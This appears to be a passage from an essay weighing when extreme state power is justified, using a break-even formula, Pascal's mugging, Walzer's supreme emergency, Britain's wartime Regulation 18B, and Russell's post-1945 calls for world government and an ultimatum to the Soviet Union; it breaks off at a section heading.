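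Caplan's 5% is the total chance of lasting world tyranny from all causes, whereas q is only the chance that a particular measure adds. The worked example also uses 5% for q, but that is a coincidence. A measure that was certain to merge all countries into one would raise Caplan's probability from 5% to 25%, so q would be 20 percentage points. With the other numbers from the first example, the break-even probability would then be 34%. A measure that left the number of countries unchanged would add almost nothing to his estimate. But he was estimating only the chance of a worldwide tyranny that lasts a thousand years, which excludes a national tyranny that lasts sixty years and would also do serious harm.

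Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. In that case q could be negative. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once no free countries were left outside it. Neither had an example of how a democracy of eight billion people would behave.

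Very little data supports any of these figures. Caplan calls the small number of observations the main obstacle, and says the linked collapses across the Soviet bloc basically count as one observation. He says his own answer involves guesswork, but defends giving numbers because they show which of two risks someone thinks is greater. When Caplan posted about the chapter on Econlib in 2005, one commenter argued that a carefully planned world constitution would make tyranny less likely. Another would not believe this without seeing the data.

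The 5% might well be too high. As 80,000 Hours points out, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and political change. If each of those four steps had a one in three chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be just over 1%. Caplan doesn't seem very alarmed. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the thought that crusades against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

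Caplan's chapter also bears on r. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan thinks such failures are typical, because people in a totalitarian state are afraid to report bad news. But Stalin also got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the whole economy's top priority. The virologist's ministry might therefore be very good at raiding garages but unlikely to learn from a junior inspector that the raids aren't finding anything.

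Although Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, he accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil". But he thinks people have too often believed a problem was intolerable when it wasn't, which is a reason not to trust the estimates of p made by advocates of drastic action.

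### How far a convincing argument should move the listener

Suppose the virologist supplies a number for every quantity, the total favours the police state, and the listener can't find a mistake. He still has to ask how often people hear a convincing case for extreme power when the proposed measure is bad.

The calculation needs a prior and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose past experience suggests that only one in a hundred proposals for extreme power would do more good than harm, so the prior odds are 1:99. Suppose also that 90% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones come with a convincing argument. The likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is then 90 divided by 30, or 3.

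Out of 1,000 such proposals, ten are good, and nine of those come with a convincing argument. The other 990 are bad, and 297 of those also come with one. So only nine of the 306 convincing arguments are for good proposals, and hearing one raises the probability that the police state is a good idea from 1% to about 3%.

These numbers are also illustrative, but 30% may be fair to the arguments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) that pseudohistory can sound very convincing to him even when it is very wrong. So can fringe medicine that traces every illness to some obscure chemical, unless he is an expert in that exact subfield. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and, almost immediately afterwards, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thinks this error rate helps explain why doctors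 ignore new studies.

Expertise helps because experts are convinced by fewer bad proposals. If a specialist would be convinced by only 3% of them, the likelihood ratio would be 30 instead of 3, and the probability would rise to about 23%. But the specialist would have to understand policing and politics as well as viruses. The listener can get some of the same benefit by asking the proposal's best-informed opponents what they think is wrong with it. Self-serving bias, discussed in the previous section, has the opposite effect. If the people making the case would run the ministry, they will find it easy to produce convincing arguments whether or not the plan is good.

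Independent evidence can move the listener much further, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose a foreign institute with nothing to gain hides a hundred of the machines in a city, and inspectors with full search powers find nearly all of them. If that result is ten times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, the odds rise from 3:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23%. Another independent result of the same strength, on a different question such as whether the courts could close the ministry down, would raise the odds to 300:99, or 75%.

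Repeated arguments from one source add little evidence. Suppose five professors read the virologist's paper and each publishes an article supporting her. A listener who treated the articles as five independent arguments would multiply five likelihood ratios of 3 to get 243, and conclude that the police state was 71% likely to be a good idea. But if the paper contains a subtle mistake, all five professors have probably repeated it. Once he has read the paper, the articles are almost as likely to appear if the proposal is bad as if it is good, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 3%. The professors would add more evidence if they collected their own data.

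Evidence also has to bear on the right claim. If the police caught somebody making a plague in a garage, nobody could dismiss the virologist's forecast as mere theory. The arrest would greatly raise p, but it would be weaker evidence about whether the country needs a police state, since the ordinary police caught the plague-maker without one.

The prior is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has a list of all proposals for extreme power and people will disagree about which past ones were good. If one in ten were good instead of one in a hundred, the same convincing argument would bring the probability to 25%, not 3%. People may also promote a prior because it benefits them. *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a hypothetical alliance of academic groups whose funding depends on certain beliefs. The alliance might push for strong priors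 against any belief that threatened a large group's funding. The makers of the gene-synthesis machines could promote a prior of one in a million for the same reason. A listener can guard against this by choosing a prior before learning who would gain from it, and by checking whether a different prior would change the conclusion.

### Enormous stakes and Pascal's mugging

A measure with a 3% chance of being good, or odds of 1:33, would still be worth supporting if a good version would do more than 33 times as much good as a bad version would do harm. Advocates can therefore make up for weak evidence by describing a bigger catastrophe. The virologist could say that her plague might kill everyone and thereby prevent the births of all the people who would have lived in the next million years. Her measure would then need only a tiny chance of success to be worth supporting.

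Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write down. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But as the stranger threatens more people, the number grows much faster than the probability that the threat is real shrinks, so someone who decides only by multiplying the two will pay.

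Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep this promise is one in 10 quadrillion, so he would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

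Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should have paid the mugger, but philosophers disagree about why. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and they consider how far that would help him plan to avoid future muggings. A person who always pays can expect more muggers, and someone who adopts a standing rule against extreme power is making a similar plan to avoid them.

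The virologist isn't a mugger, because she gives a one in ten chance of an attack and has published work to support it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, when it applies only if the probability is also very small. The distinction isn't always obvious. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, which a stranger in a pub uses to argue for a free pint. A useful test is whether the advocate's conclusion would change if the probability were a thousand times lower. If it wouldn't, the conclusion rests entirely on the size of the disaster, and no discovery about viruses or garages could change it.

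Hiller and Hasan (2023) point out in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that Pascal has been thinking only about the reward the mugger mentioned. If there are many other rewards of the same kind that he might get by keeping his wallet, he can discount the mugger's offer. Similarly, a tiny chance that a police state would save humanity's whole future doesn't settle whether to support one if there is also a tiny chance that it would ruin that future.

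In the first worked example, the break-even probability was 10%, and it falls only to 8% if both outcomes are permanent. Suppose that the catastrophe is extinction and the tyranny lasts for ever, so that C and T are both a million times larger, while k, the certain harm to people alive now, is unchanged. Then k is negligible compared with C, but T is still four-fifths of C, so the break-even probability is 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, which is 8%.

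The stakes would matter far more if the catastrophe were permanent but the tyranny were temporary. If the tyranny would collapse after fifty years and people would then recover, T would stay the same as C grew, and even a small chance of extinction could justify the measure. So anyone who argues from the size of the catastrophe has to show that the tyranny would end. That is hard to show for a world government with no rivals. It is easier for a police state in one country, but such a state is also much less likely to prevent extinction.

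People also disagree about how bad a permanent tyranny would be. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were twice as bad, the break-even probability with permanent stakes would be 20%. But he also imagines a regime that makes people docile with drugs or genetic engineering, and so needs little violence. Someone who thought life under this regime was worth living, and only a tenth as bad as extinction, would get a break-even probability of 1%. Evidence can't settle that disagreement, since the two sides may agree about everything that would happen.

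### Thresholds without numbers

A listener who decides he can't put a sensible value on most of these quantities can still have a threshold. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer (1977) describes one for breaking the most serious rule of war, which is not to kill civilians deliberately. He allows a country to break it in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Countries at war often say they are desperate, but Walzer asks what defeat would mean, because losing a province isn't like losing millions of people to murder or exile.

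Walzer's example is Britain's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. Early in the war British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The bombers could not aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. Britain had no other way to attack Germany itself, and a Nazi victory seemed both close and immeasurably awful. Walzer concludes that a leader might then have to "wager this determinate crime" against the greater evil. The bombing that followed killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. He thinks the two conditions for a supreme emergency were met at the same time only from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942.

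Walzer declines to put a probability on a German victory, because he doesn't know what it was or how anyone could calculate it. He also doubts that different figures would affect the moral argument unless they were very different. But he says that the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the easier the bombing was to justify. He requires the leader to have studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives. These conditions deal with much the same things as p and r. But r was a problem for Britain too. Churchill said in 1940 that only the bombers could bring victory, and Walzer replies that nobody had a right to such certainty. He notes that many experts now think the war might have ended sooner if more of the bombers had attacked targets such as oil refineries.

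In a preface he added in 2006, Walzer applies a similar standard to the invasion of Iraq. The case for the war held up only if one was optimistic about the harm it would do, and he argues that leaders aren't morally allowed such optimism when they impose the risks on other people. The same principle would require the virologist to use a pessimistic value for q, because most of the people who would live with the result haven't agreed to it.

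Her plague easily passes Walzer's test of horror, but an attack at some point in the next twenty years isn't imminent. The break-even formula doesn't include imminence. Walzer's reason for caring about it makes sense, because a country with twenty years to spare can try vaccines and inspections and find out whether they work. But some dangers may be impossible to stop by the time they are imminent. If ten thousand people already own the machines when the first plague begins, no police state could find them all in time. A better condition might be that waiting any longer would remove the last chance to act. But that claim is much easier to make falsely, because it is harder for listeners to check than a claim that an army is on the border.

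A supreme emergency is also temporary. Britain could stop bombing when the danger passed, but the virologist's police state would have to last as long as the machines do.

Critics say that Walzer's exception is inconsistent with his own attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the exception as narrow and "tightly cabined". Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether a country's enemies could use it too. That question matters for any threshold a listener might adopt, because a government he distrusts could claim to have reached it. He shouldn't accept the virologist's evidence as a reason for his allies to run the police state unless he would also accept it as a reason for his political opponents to do so.

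Walzer's position resembles threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes this as the view that moral rules hold until the consequences of following them become bad enough, and that the consequences then determine what is right. For example, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. The alternative is to treat the rule as absolute, as Kant did when he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

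Some threshold deontologists set one threshold for every rule. Others raise the threshold with the seriousness of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail takes less justification than stepping on a baby. The second approach suits a rule about government power better, since suspending elections for a month is a much smaller wrong than abolishing them.

The usual objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If torture is permissible to save a thousand people, it's hard to explain why it isn't permissible to save 900. Scott Alexander met this difficulty when he tried to say how many lost subscribers would justify spreading misinformation. A related objection is that the sliding version may just be a way of weighing consequences that gives extra weight to the wrongs a person commits themselves. A listener could accept this and put the extra weight into the formula. If he counts the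 police state's harm at three times its size, the break-even probability in the first worked example rises from 10% to 30%. The multiplier is no less arbitrary than a threshold, but other people can see it and dispute it.

Thresholds also give people a reason to reach them. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines a case in which the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold for killing an innocent person to save them. It might then be permissible to drag one more person into danger, because the killing would now be allowed and would save everyone, including the person who was dragged in. In politics, people can reach a threshold just by changing an estimate. If the listener announced that he would support the police state once the chance of an attack reached 20%, he should expect many reports to inflate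 the chance to just above that figure. He would do better to name conditions that the virologist can't meet by revising her own figures, such as a successful trial of the searches by people who don't expect to run the ministry.

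## Britain's emergency powers in the Second World War

On 22 May 1940 the British government took power over everyone's labour and property. German tanks had reached the Channel coast of France two days earlier, so ministers were responding to a visible threat rather than a forecast. The government later gave up nearly all of this power, which makes this the best historical argument for sometimes making exceptions to the rule against advocating extreme government power.

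### Control over persons and property

Parliament passed the main statute, the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939*, ten days before Britain declared war. The Act let ministers make Defence Regulations, which had the force of law without a new statute. Under them the government could detain people without trial, search any premises, take over property and suspend other Acts of Parliament. But the Act ruled out conscription into the forces or industry, and courts martial for civilians.

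Sir Samuel Hoare, the home secretary, called the powers "very wide, very drastic and very comprehensive" (Hansard, 1939). At the opposition's request, he had added a sunset clause, so the Act would expire after a year unless both Houses asked to renew it. Parliament could also annul any regulation within 28 days. Some MPs proposed a full review after two months if war hadn't broken out, but Hoare refused (Hansard, 1939). He also refused to let a judge make the final decision on detention, which he said "must be an Executive act" (Hansard, 1939).

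The 1940 Act removed the bar on industrial conscription. Clement Attlee, whose Labour Party had just joined Winston Churchill's coalition, told Parliament that the minister of labour could now direct anyone to do any work and set their pay and hours (Hansard, 1940). The state would control some firms outright and tax excess profits at 100%. From late 1943 the government used its power over labour to send about one in ten young conscripts, chosen by ballot, to work in the coal mines.

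The Bill passed both Houses in about three hours, according to a press report from the time, Papers Past's *Using Resources*. James Maxton, a left-wing MP, worried that the government was exploiting a time when people "tend to get nervy" to take liberties it didn't need. He didn't force a vote because he expected to lose by a ludicrous margin.

### Detention under Regulation 18B

Regulation 18B allowed the home secretary to imprison people who had committed no crime. The first version, issued on 1 September 1939, required only that he be "satisfied" that detention was necessary. The Liberal MP Dingle Foot moved to annul it, objecting that a prisoner couldn't cross-examine his accusers and might never learn why he was in prison (Hansard, *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*). The MP Edith Summerskill asked whether the new home secretary, Sir John Anderson, was treating them like "natives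 of Bengal", where he had been governor. The government avoided a vote by promising a new version. From November, Anderson needed "reasonable cause to believe" that someone had hostile origins or associations, or had recently acted against the country's defence.

The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson describes what followed in a 1987 lecture, *Rhetoric, Reality, and Regulation 18B*. Before the war the security service, MI5, had expected to detain about 50 people. At the end of April 1940 the government was holding 58. On 22 May the cabinet decided to cripple Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists by locking up its leaders. Few of them fitted the November wording, so the government amended 18B that day to cover members of organisations with enemy sympathies. The party remained legal until the government banned it in July. By then the government was holding some 400 people for belonging to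 it.

Anderson made 826 orders in June, out of 1,847 made during the whole war. Simpson calculates that spending even ten minutes on each June order would have taken Anderson 137 hours.

| Date | People held under 18B |
|---|---|
| End of April 1940 | 58 |
| End of June 1940 | 953 |
| End of August 1940 (peak month) | 1,428 |
| End of 1942 | 486 |
| End of 1943 | 266 |
| End of 1944 | 65 |
| End of the war in Europe, May 1945 | 11 |

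Detainees could object to an advisory committee, but their lawyers couldn't attend. The committee relied on an MI5 statement that the detainee never saw, and its chairman, Norman Birkett, wrote that it resolved any doubt "in favour of the country". Even so, the committees had recommended release in 657 of the 1,026 reviewed cases that the Home Office had decided by the end of January 1941. Anderson had always accepted their recommendations. His successor, Herbert Morrison, kept 75 of the 657 locked up. More than half of the detainees in these cases were still freed despite such an unfair review, so the original decisions to detain them were probably very careless.

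The police also used the regulation for other purposes. Harry Sabini belonged to a racecourse protection gang. He was born in London to an Italian father and an English mother, had never visited Italy and spoke no Italian. The police suggested that enemy agents might choose him to lead an insurrection, and he spent nine months in detention as a man of "hostile associations".

### Liversidge v Anderson

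The courts ordered the release of only one 18B detainee, Captain Charles Budd, and the police re-arrested him ten days later. Robert Liversidge's case established that the courts would do little for detainees. Liversidge, an intelligence officer in the Royal Air Force, had lied about his birthplace and parents when he applied to join, because he feared the force would reject the son of a Russian rabbi. Anderson ordered his detention in May 1940 for "hostile associations". The advisory committee found this "really difficult to substantiate" and saw no reason to think him disloyal, but recommended keeping him in prison because he knew secrets.

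Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what Anderson's reasonable cause had been. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled four to one that Anderson didn't have to answer. Viscount Maugham, in the majority, held that the regulation required only that the home secretary honestly think he had reasonable cause. He argued that the decision would often depend on secret reports that no court could safely disclose, and that a minister answered to Parliament for it.

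Lord Atkin dissented. He pointed out that when an arrest requires reasonable cause, a court can check whether the police officer had it. He noted that the government had deliberately replaced the word "satisfied" in 1939. He said the question was whether "If a man has" could mean "If a man thinks he has", and he accused judges of being "more executive minded than the executive". Green (2021), in *In this country amid the clash of arms the laws are not*, recounts that the other law lords shunned Atkin. In 1979 Lord Diplock said in the same court that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

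Simpson doubts that Atkin's reading would have freed many people, because Atkin would still have let the home secretary withhold confidential evidence. On the same day, Atkin agreed to dismiss the appeal of Ben Greene, a Quaker pacifist whom MI5 had accused of treason. By then Greene's solicitor had persuaded one of MI5's agents to retract his story, but too late for the appeal. A second advisory committee hearing led to Greene's release in January 1942.

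Most of the emergency powers belong on the second step of the scale, because they had an end date and Parliament could revoke them. Regulation 18B came close to the third step after the ruling, because the home secretary could then imprison almost anyone if he acted in good faith and got the paperwork right.

### The internment of refugees

The government detained far more foreigners than British subjects. In May 1940 Churchill told the cabinet he wanted "a very large round-up" of enemy aliens, meaning citizens of enemy countries. The government interned about 30,000, many of them Jews who had fled Hitler. It used the royal prerogative, an old power of the Crown that needed no statute and which the courts wouldn't review.

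The government also sent some internees overseas. In July a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, a ship taking internees and prisoners to Canada, and about 800 people died. Later that month Anderson told the Commons that internment had been inevitable after the fall of Belgium, Holland and France, but admitted many mistakes. According to JTA's *Anderson Promises to Rectify 'mistakes' on Aliens; Advisory Body Set Up* (1940), he promised to publish categories of people to exempt and a procedure for release. The government freed most of the refugees over the following year. Simpson says legal proceedings played no part in reversing the policy, so the credit belongs to critics inside and outside Parliament.

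### What people knew in May 1940

The danger to Britain was obvious without a model. Germany had overrun Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and most of Belgium within weeks, and was cutting off the British army in France. Nobody knew the probability of an invasion, but this was the kind of danger that Walzer later called a supreme emergency. Control of industry was also clearly relevant to the danger, because Britain needed aircraft and guns quickly and the government could move workers and materials to the factories that made them.

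The evidence for mass detention was much weaker. Many people attributed Germany's quick victories to a "fifth column" of secret helpers in the defeated countries, which Simpson calls mythical. In Britain, tribunals had already examined more than 70,000 Germans and Austrians and recommended interning only about 600. Interning the leading fascists was easier to defend, since ministers probably feared that Mosley would work for a negotiated peace that made him prime minister. The threat from the German army justified controlling the factories, but it was almost no evidence that any particular refugee was a spy. In the break-even formula, the chance of catastrophe was high for every measure, but the share of the danger that interning refugees could remove was probably close to zero.

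### The checks that survived

Parliament kept meeting throughout the war and could still bring down a government. A debate on the failed campaign in Norway had ended Neville Chamberlain's premiership less than two weeks before the 1940 Act. Regulation 18B also required the home secretary to report every month how many people he was holding and how often he had overruled the committees. MPs used the figures to question him. When Morrison rejected the committees' advice in 55 cases, one MP asked him why, and Hansard records his reply that he had judged the same facts differently.

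The renewal votes were a weaker check. The 1940 Act had extended the original Act's term to two years, so the first renewal came in 1941, and Parliament renewed the powers every summer until the war in Europe ended. The Lords motions of 1941 and 1942 each take up no more than two columns in Hansard (1941) and Hansard (1942), which suggests that hardly anyone objected. But a government that wanted to keep the powers after the war would have needed the same votes, and members would then have had less reason to agree. In May 1945 Churchill's government introduced a Bill, listed in Hansard (1945), to allow renewals for less than a year.

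Newspapers could also criticise the government. Four days after the Liversidge ruling, The Spectator (1941) wrote that the courts had settled what the law was, but the public and Parliament could still decide what it ought to be. This freedom had limits, since Morrison banned the communist *Daily Worker* in 1941.

Elections were the most damaged check on government. Parliament repeatedly postponed the general election due by 1940, though it still held by-elections for vacant seats. When the general election was held in July 1945, voters replaced Churchill with Attlee. Churchill had just led Britain to victory in Europe and still had emergency powers, but he resigned on the day of the result.

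### Identity cards and other leftovers

The government revoked Regulation 18B in May 1945, and most of the 1939 Act expired in February 1946. Economic controls lasted longer because later statutes kept many of the regulations in force, a ratchet effect that was slowly reversed. Meat rationing continued until 1954. The UK Parliament's *Emergency Laws (Repeal) Act 1959* ended what remained of the 1939 Act but preserved a few regulations, including one on the control of industry. The last of them expired at the end of 1964, according to Military Wiki's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*.

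Identity cards lasted nearly seven years after the war. Keeping the main emergency powers required a vote in both Houses, but the National Registration Act 1939 had no annual renewal vote. A speaker complained in Hansard (1951) that the Act ran until the government formally declared the emergency over, and that no government had done so. Ministers could therefore keep the scheme going by doing nothing. The cards stayed even though Aneurin Bevan, a cabinet minister, objected to such "internal passports" in 1947 (Statewatch, *Identity cards in the UK*).

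In December 1950, Constable Harold Muckle stopped a car driven by Harry Willcock, a Liberal, and demanded to see his identity card. Willcock refused. The Independent recounts that Muckle gave him a form telling him to produce the card at a police station, and Willcock threw the form on the pavement. Magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment.

Willcock appealed and lost in June 1951, because the Act was still in force. But Lord Goddard, the lord chief justice, criticised the police for demanding cards from every motorist they stopped. In *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, Mr Justice Devlin also warned that the continuing emergency might come to look like "a sort of statutory fiction". Hansard (1951) shows that within a week London's police had orders to demand cards only when absolutely necessary. Attlee, by then prime minister, said only that he was keeping the emergency laws under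 review. He lost office that October, and Churchill's new government ended the duty to carry a card on 21 February 1952. In *Harry Willcock*, the historian Mark Egan (2014) thinks the case helped lead to abolition.

### Where the rule should have yielded

Someone following the rule in May 1940 should have supported both Acts. The threat was obvious, milder measures were unlikely to mobilise the country as quickly, and the powers had an end date. The government had also given up similar powers after the First World War, which was some reason to expect it to do so again. The same person should have joined the MPs who wanted a judge to decide on detentions, and should have opposed interning refugees whom a tribunal had already cleared. They might have accepted the detention of Mosley's closest associates if each had a prompt hearing.

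Britain's survival doesn't prove that it needed all these powers, since the navy, the air force and the Channel might have been enough. According to the UK Parliament's page *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940*, some historians regard the Act as mainly a symbolic gesture to intimidate the enemy. The case is better evidence that the powers were reversible, at least in a country where ministers had to answer to MPs every week and eventually to voters.

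The British government treated people worse in India, where they couldn't vote it out. In August 1942 the British authorities there arrested Mohandas Gandhi and, over the following months, tens of thousands of others in the campaign for independence. They held Gandhi without trial until 1944. Churchill's cabinet was responsible for both countries, so ministers' good intentions can't explain why people in Britain fared better. A more likely explanation is that ministers had to answer to Parliament and the voters in Britain, and a country without those checks can't count on getting its liberties back.

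Even Britain had the advantage of a war with a clear end. In May 1945 everyone could see that the reason for locking up fascists had gone, and a minister who wanted to keep them locked up would have had to come up with a new reason.

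## Calls for world government and preventive war after the atomic bomb

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 introduced a danger with no end in sight, and some of the most famous thinkers of the time concluded that only a world authority could remove it.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945) when he learned of the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. Only the United States could make atomic bombs then, but he assumed that Russia and the British Empire would soon make their own. He thought that if both sides used them in the next war, every large city would disappear and the survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. He wrote that "either war or civilization must end", and that to end war, an international authority would have to control all the uranium, all the bombs and all the factories that made them, with enough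 soldiers to guard them.

Russell was right that the bomb would spread. As the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) pointed out in *The Atomic Issue*, nobody could keep the secret, because scientists had known the main principles for decades. It was much less certain that countries with the bomb would use it on each other.

Albert Einstein reached a similar conclusion in 1945, proposing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hand all their military strength to a world government. He admitted that he feared such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) he was willing to start without the Soviet Union, as long as it could join later. Members would not be allowed to leave, and he accepted that this created a risk of civil war (in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes*, 2008).

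This kind of world government belongs on the fourth step of the scale, global power with no outside rival. Russell wanted it to deal only with international security, so that countries could remain socialist or capitalist as they liked. But he also wanted it to be too powerful to resist, which raises Caplan's worry about world government.

### The Baruch Plan

Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he recalled the early impression that it might end great wars. In early 1946 he was the physicist on a five-member board that advised the American government on international control of the new technology. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed his lead in recommending an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of atomic energy.

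The board wanted the authority to own the dangerous plants because it thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who visits a government's plant has to judge how the government intends to use it. If only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its owner intends.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, available on Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with raw uranium. It would license and inspect other atomic activities, and its inspectors could enter any country. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating. The United States would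 stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

Baruch's main addition to the board's report was punishment for violations. The board had left enforcement out to avoid any suggestion that America mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months. He therefore wanted swift penalties that none of the five great powers on the Security Council could block: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

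The plan would have given the authority much less power than Einstein's world government. The authority would have controlled one industry and interfered as little as possible with everything else. But punishing a great power would probably have meant war, and Baruch didn't say whose army would fight it. The plan could have remained strict regulation or grown into something close to a world government, depending on how its members enforced it.

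Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and only then discuss how to check compliance. He insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances", according to The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). Other delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

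A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet cables showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy account says the Americans never considered concessions on the main proposal.

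### Russell's ultimatum

Russell had expected both governments to refuse to pool their weapons, so he looked for a way to make the Soviet Union agree. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia and set up a world empire with the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he advocated something fairly close to it. America and its allies would form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to consider, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find" (quoted by Blitz in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*). But Russell set conditions, which Perkins (1994) lists in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*: peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war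 must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government must be democratic, and the aim must be a system that makes wars less likely.

Russell's fullest defence of firmness was "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in October 1946. Five American periodicals had refused it, according to *BRACERS Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalogue of his letters. Russell had supported appeasing Hitler at the time, as a pacifist, but he now argued that giving way had encouraged Hitler to demand more, until Britain and France found a demand intolerable and went to war. He expected concessions to Stalin to have the same result.

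In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet leaders weren't in a hurry because they believed communism was sure to win eventually. He recommended containing them patiently. He also warned that a public threat could leave them unable to back down without humiliation, even if they saw that backing down was sensible. If he was right, an ultimatum would have made the Soviet Union less likely to comply. Russell never publicly answered Kennan, which Blitz counts as a weakness in Russell's case.

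In December 1947 Russell told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could invite Russia to join and add that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought Russia would probably give in. According to The Spectator (1947), he wanted more than the American plan because inspection might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them once a war began.

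Russell's defenders distinguish this threat from a call to attack. Blitz compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty unless he confesses, but who wants only the confession. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, and Russell said in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". The distinction therefore matters less the more likely the Soviet Union was to refuse. If the chance of refusal was 10%, Russell was proposing a 10% chance of war, but if it was 90%, his proposal was close to a call to attack.

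Russell came to think a Soviet refusal more likely in 1948, after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In March he gave no opinion on whether the Russians would comply with an ultimatum. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he didn't think they would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but still thought it would be worthwhile. He hoped he was wrong about the Russians. Perkins considers this letter the only place where Russell recommended an ultimatum that he expected to fail.

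The break-even formula shows how Russell could accept such harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an early war would be a tenth as bad as a later one with bombs on both sides, that the Soviet Union had a 90% chance of refusing, and that the resulting world government would only halve the danger of the later war, since a civil war would still be possible. If the early war is the only harm counted, the ultimatum breaks even when the later war has an 18% chance of happening. If the world government also adds Caplan's 20 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny, and that tyranny would be four-fifths as bad as the later war, the break-even probability rises to 50%. In the early 1950s Russell put the odds of war at six to four, or 60%, so under these assumptions the ultimatum would still have been worth it.

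But this result depends on the early war being short. Declassified figures show that the United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, when the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. If the early war would have been three-tenths as bad as the later one, the break-even probability is 86%. The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell couldn't have known how small it was, though he could have recognized that he was only guessing the war would be quick.

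### The Westminster School talk and the denials

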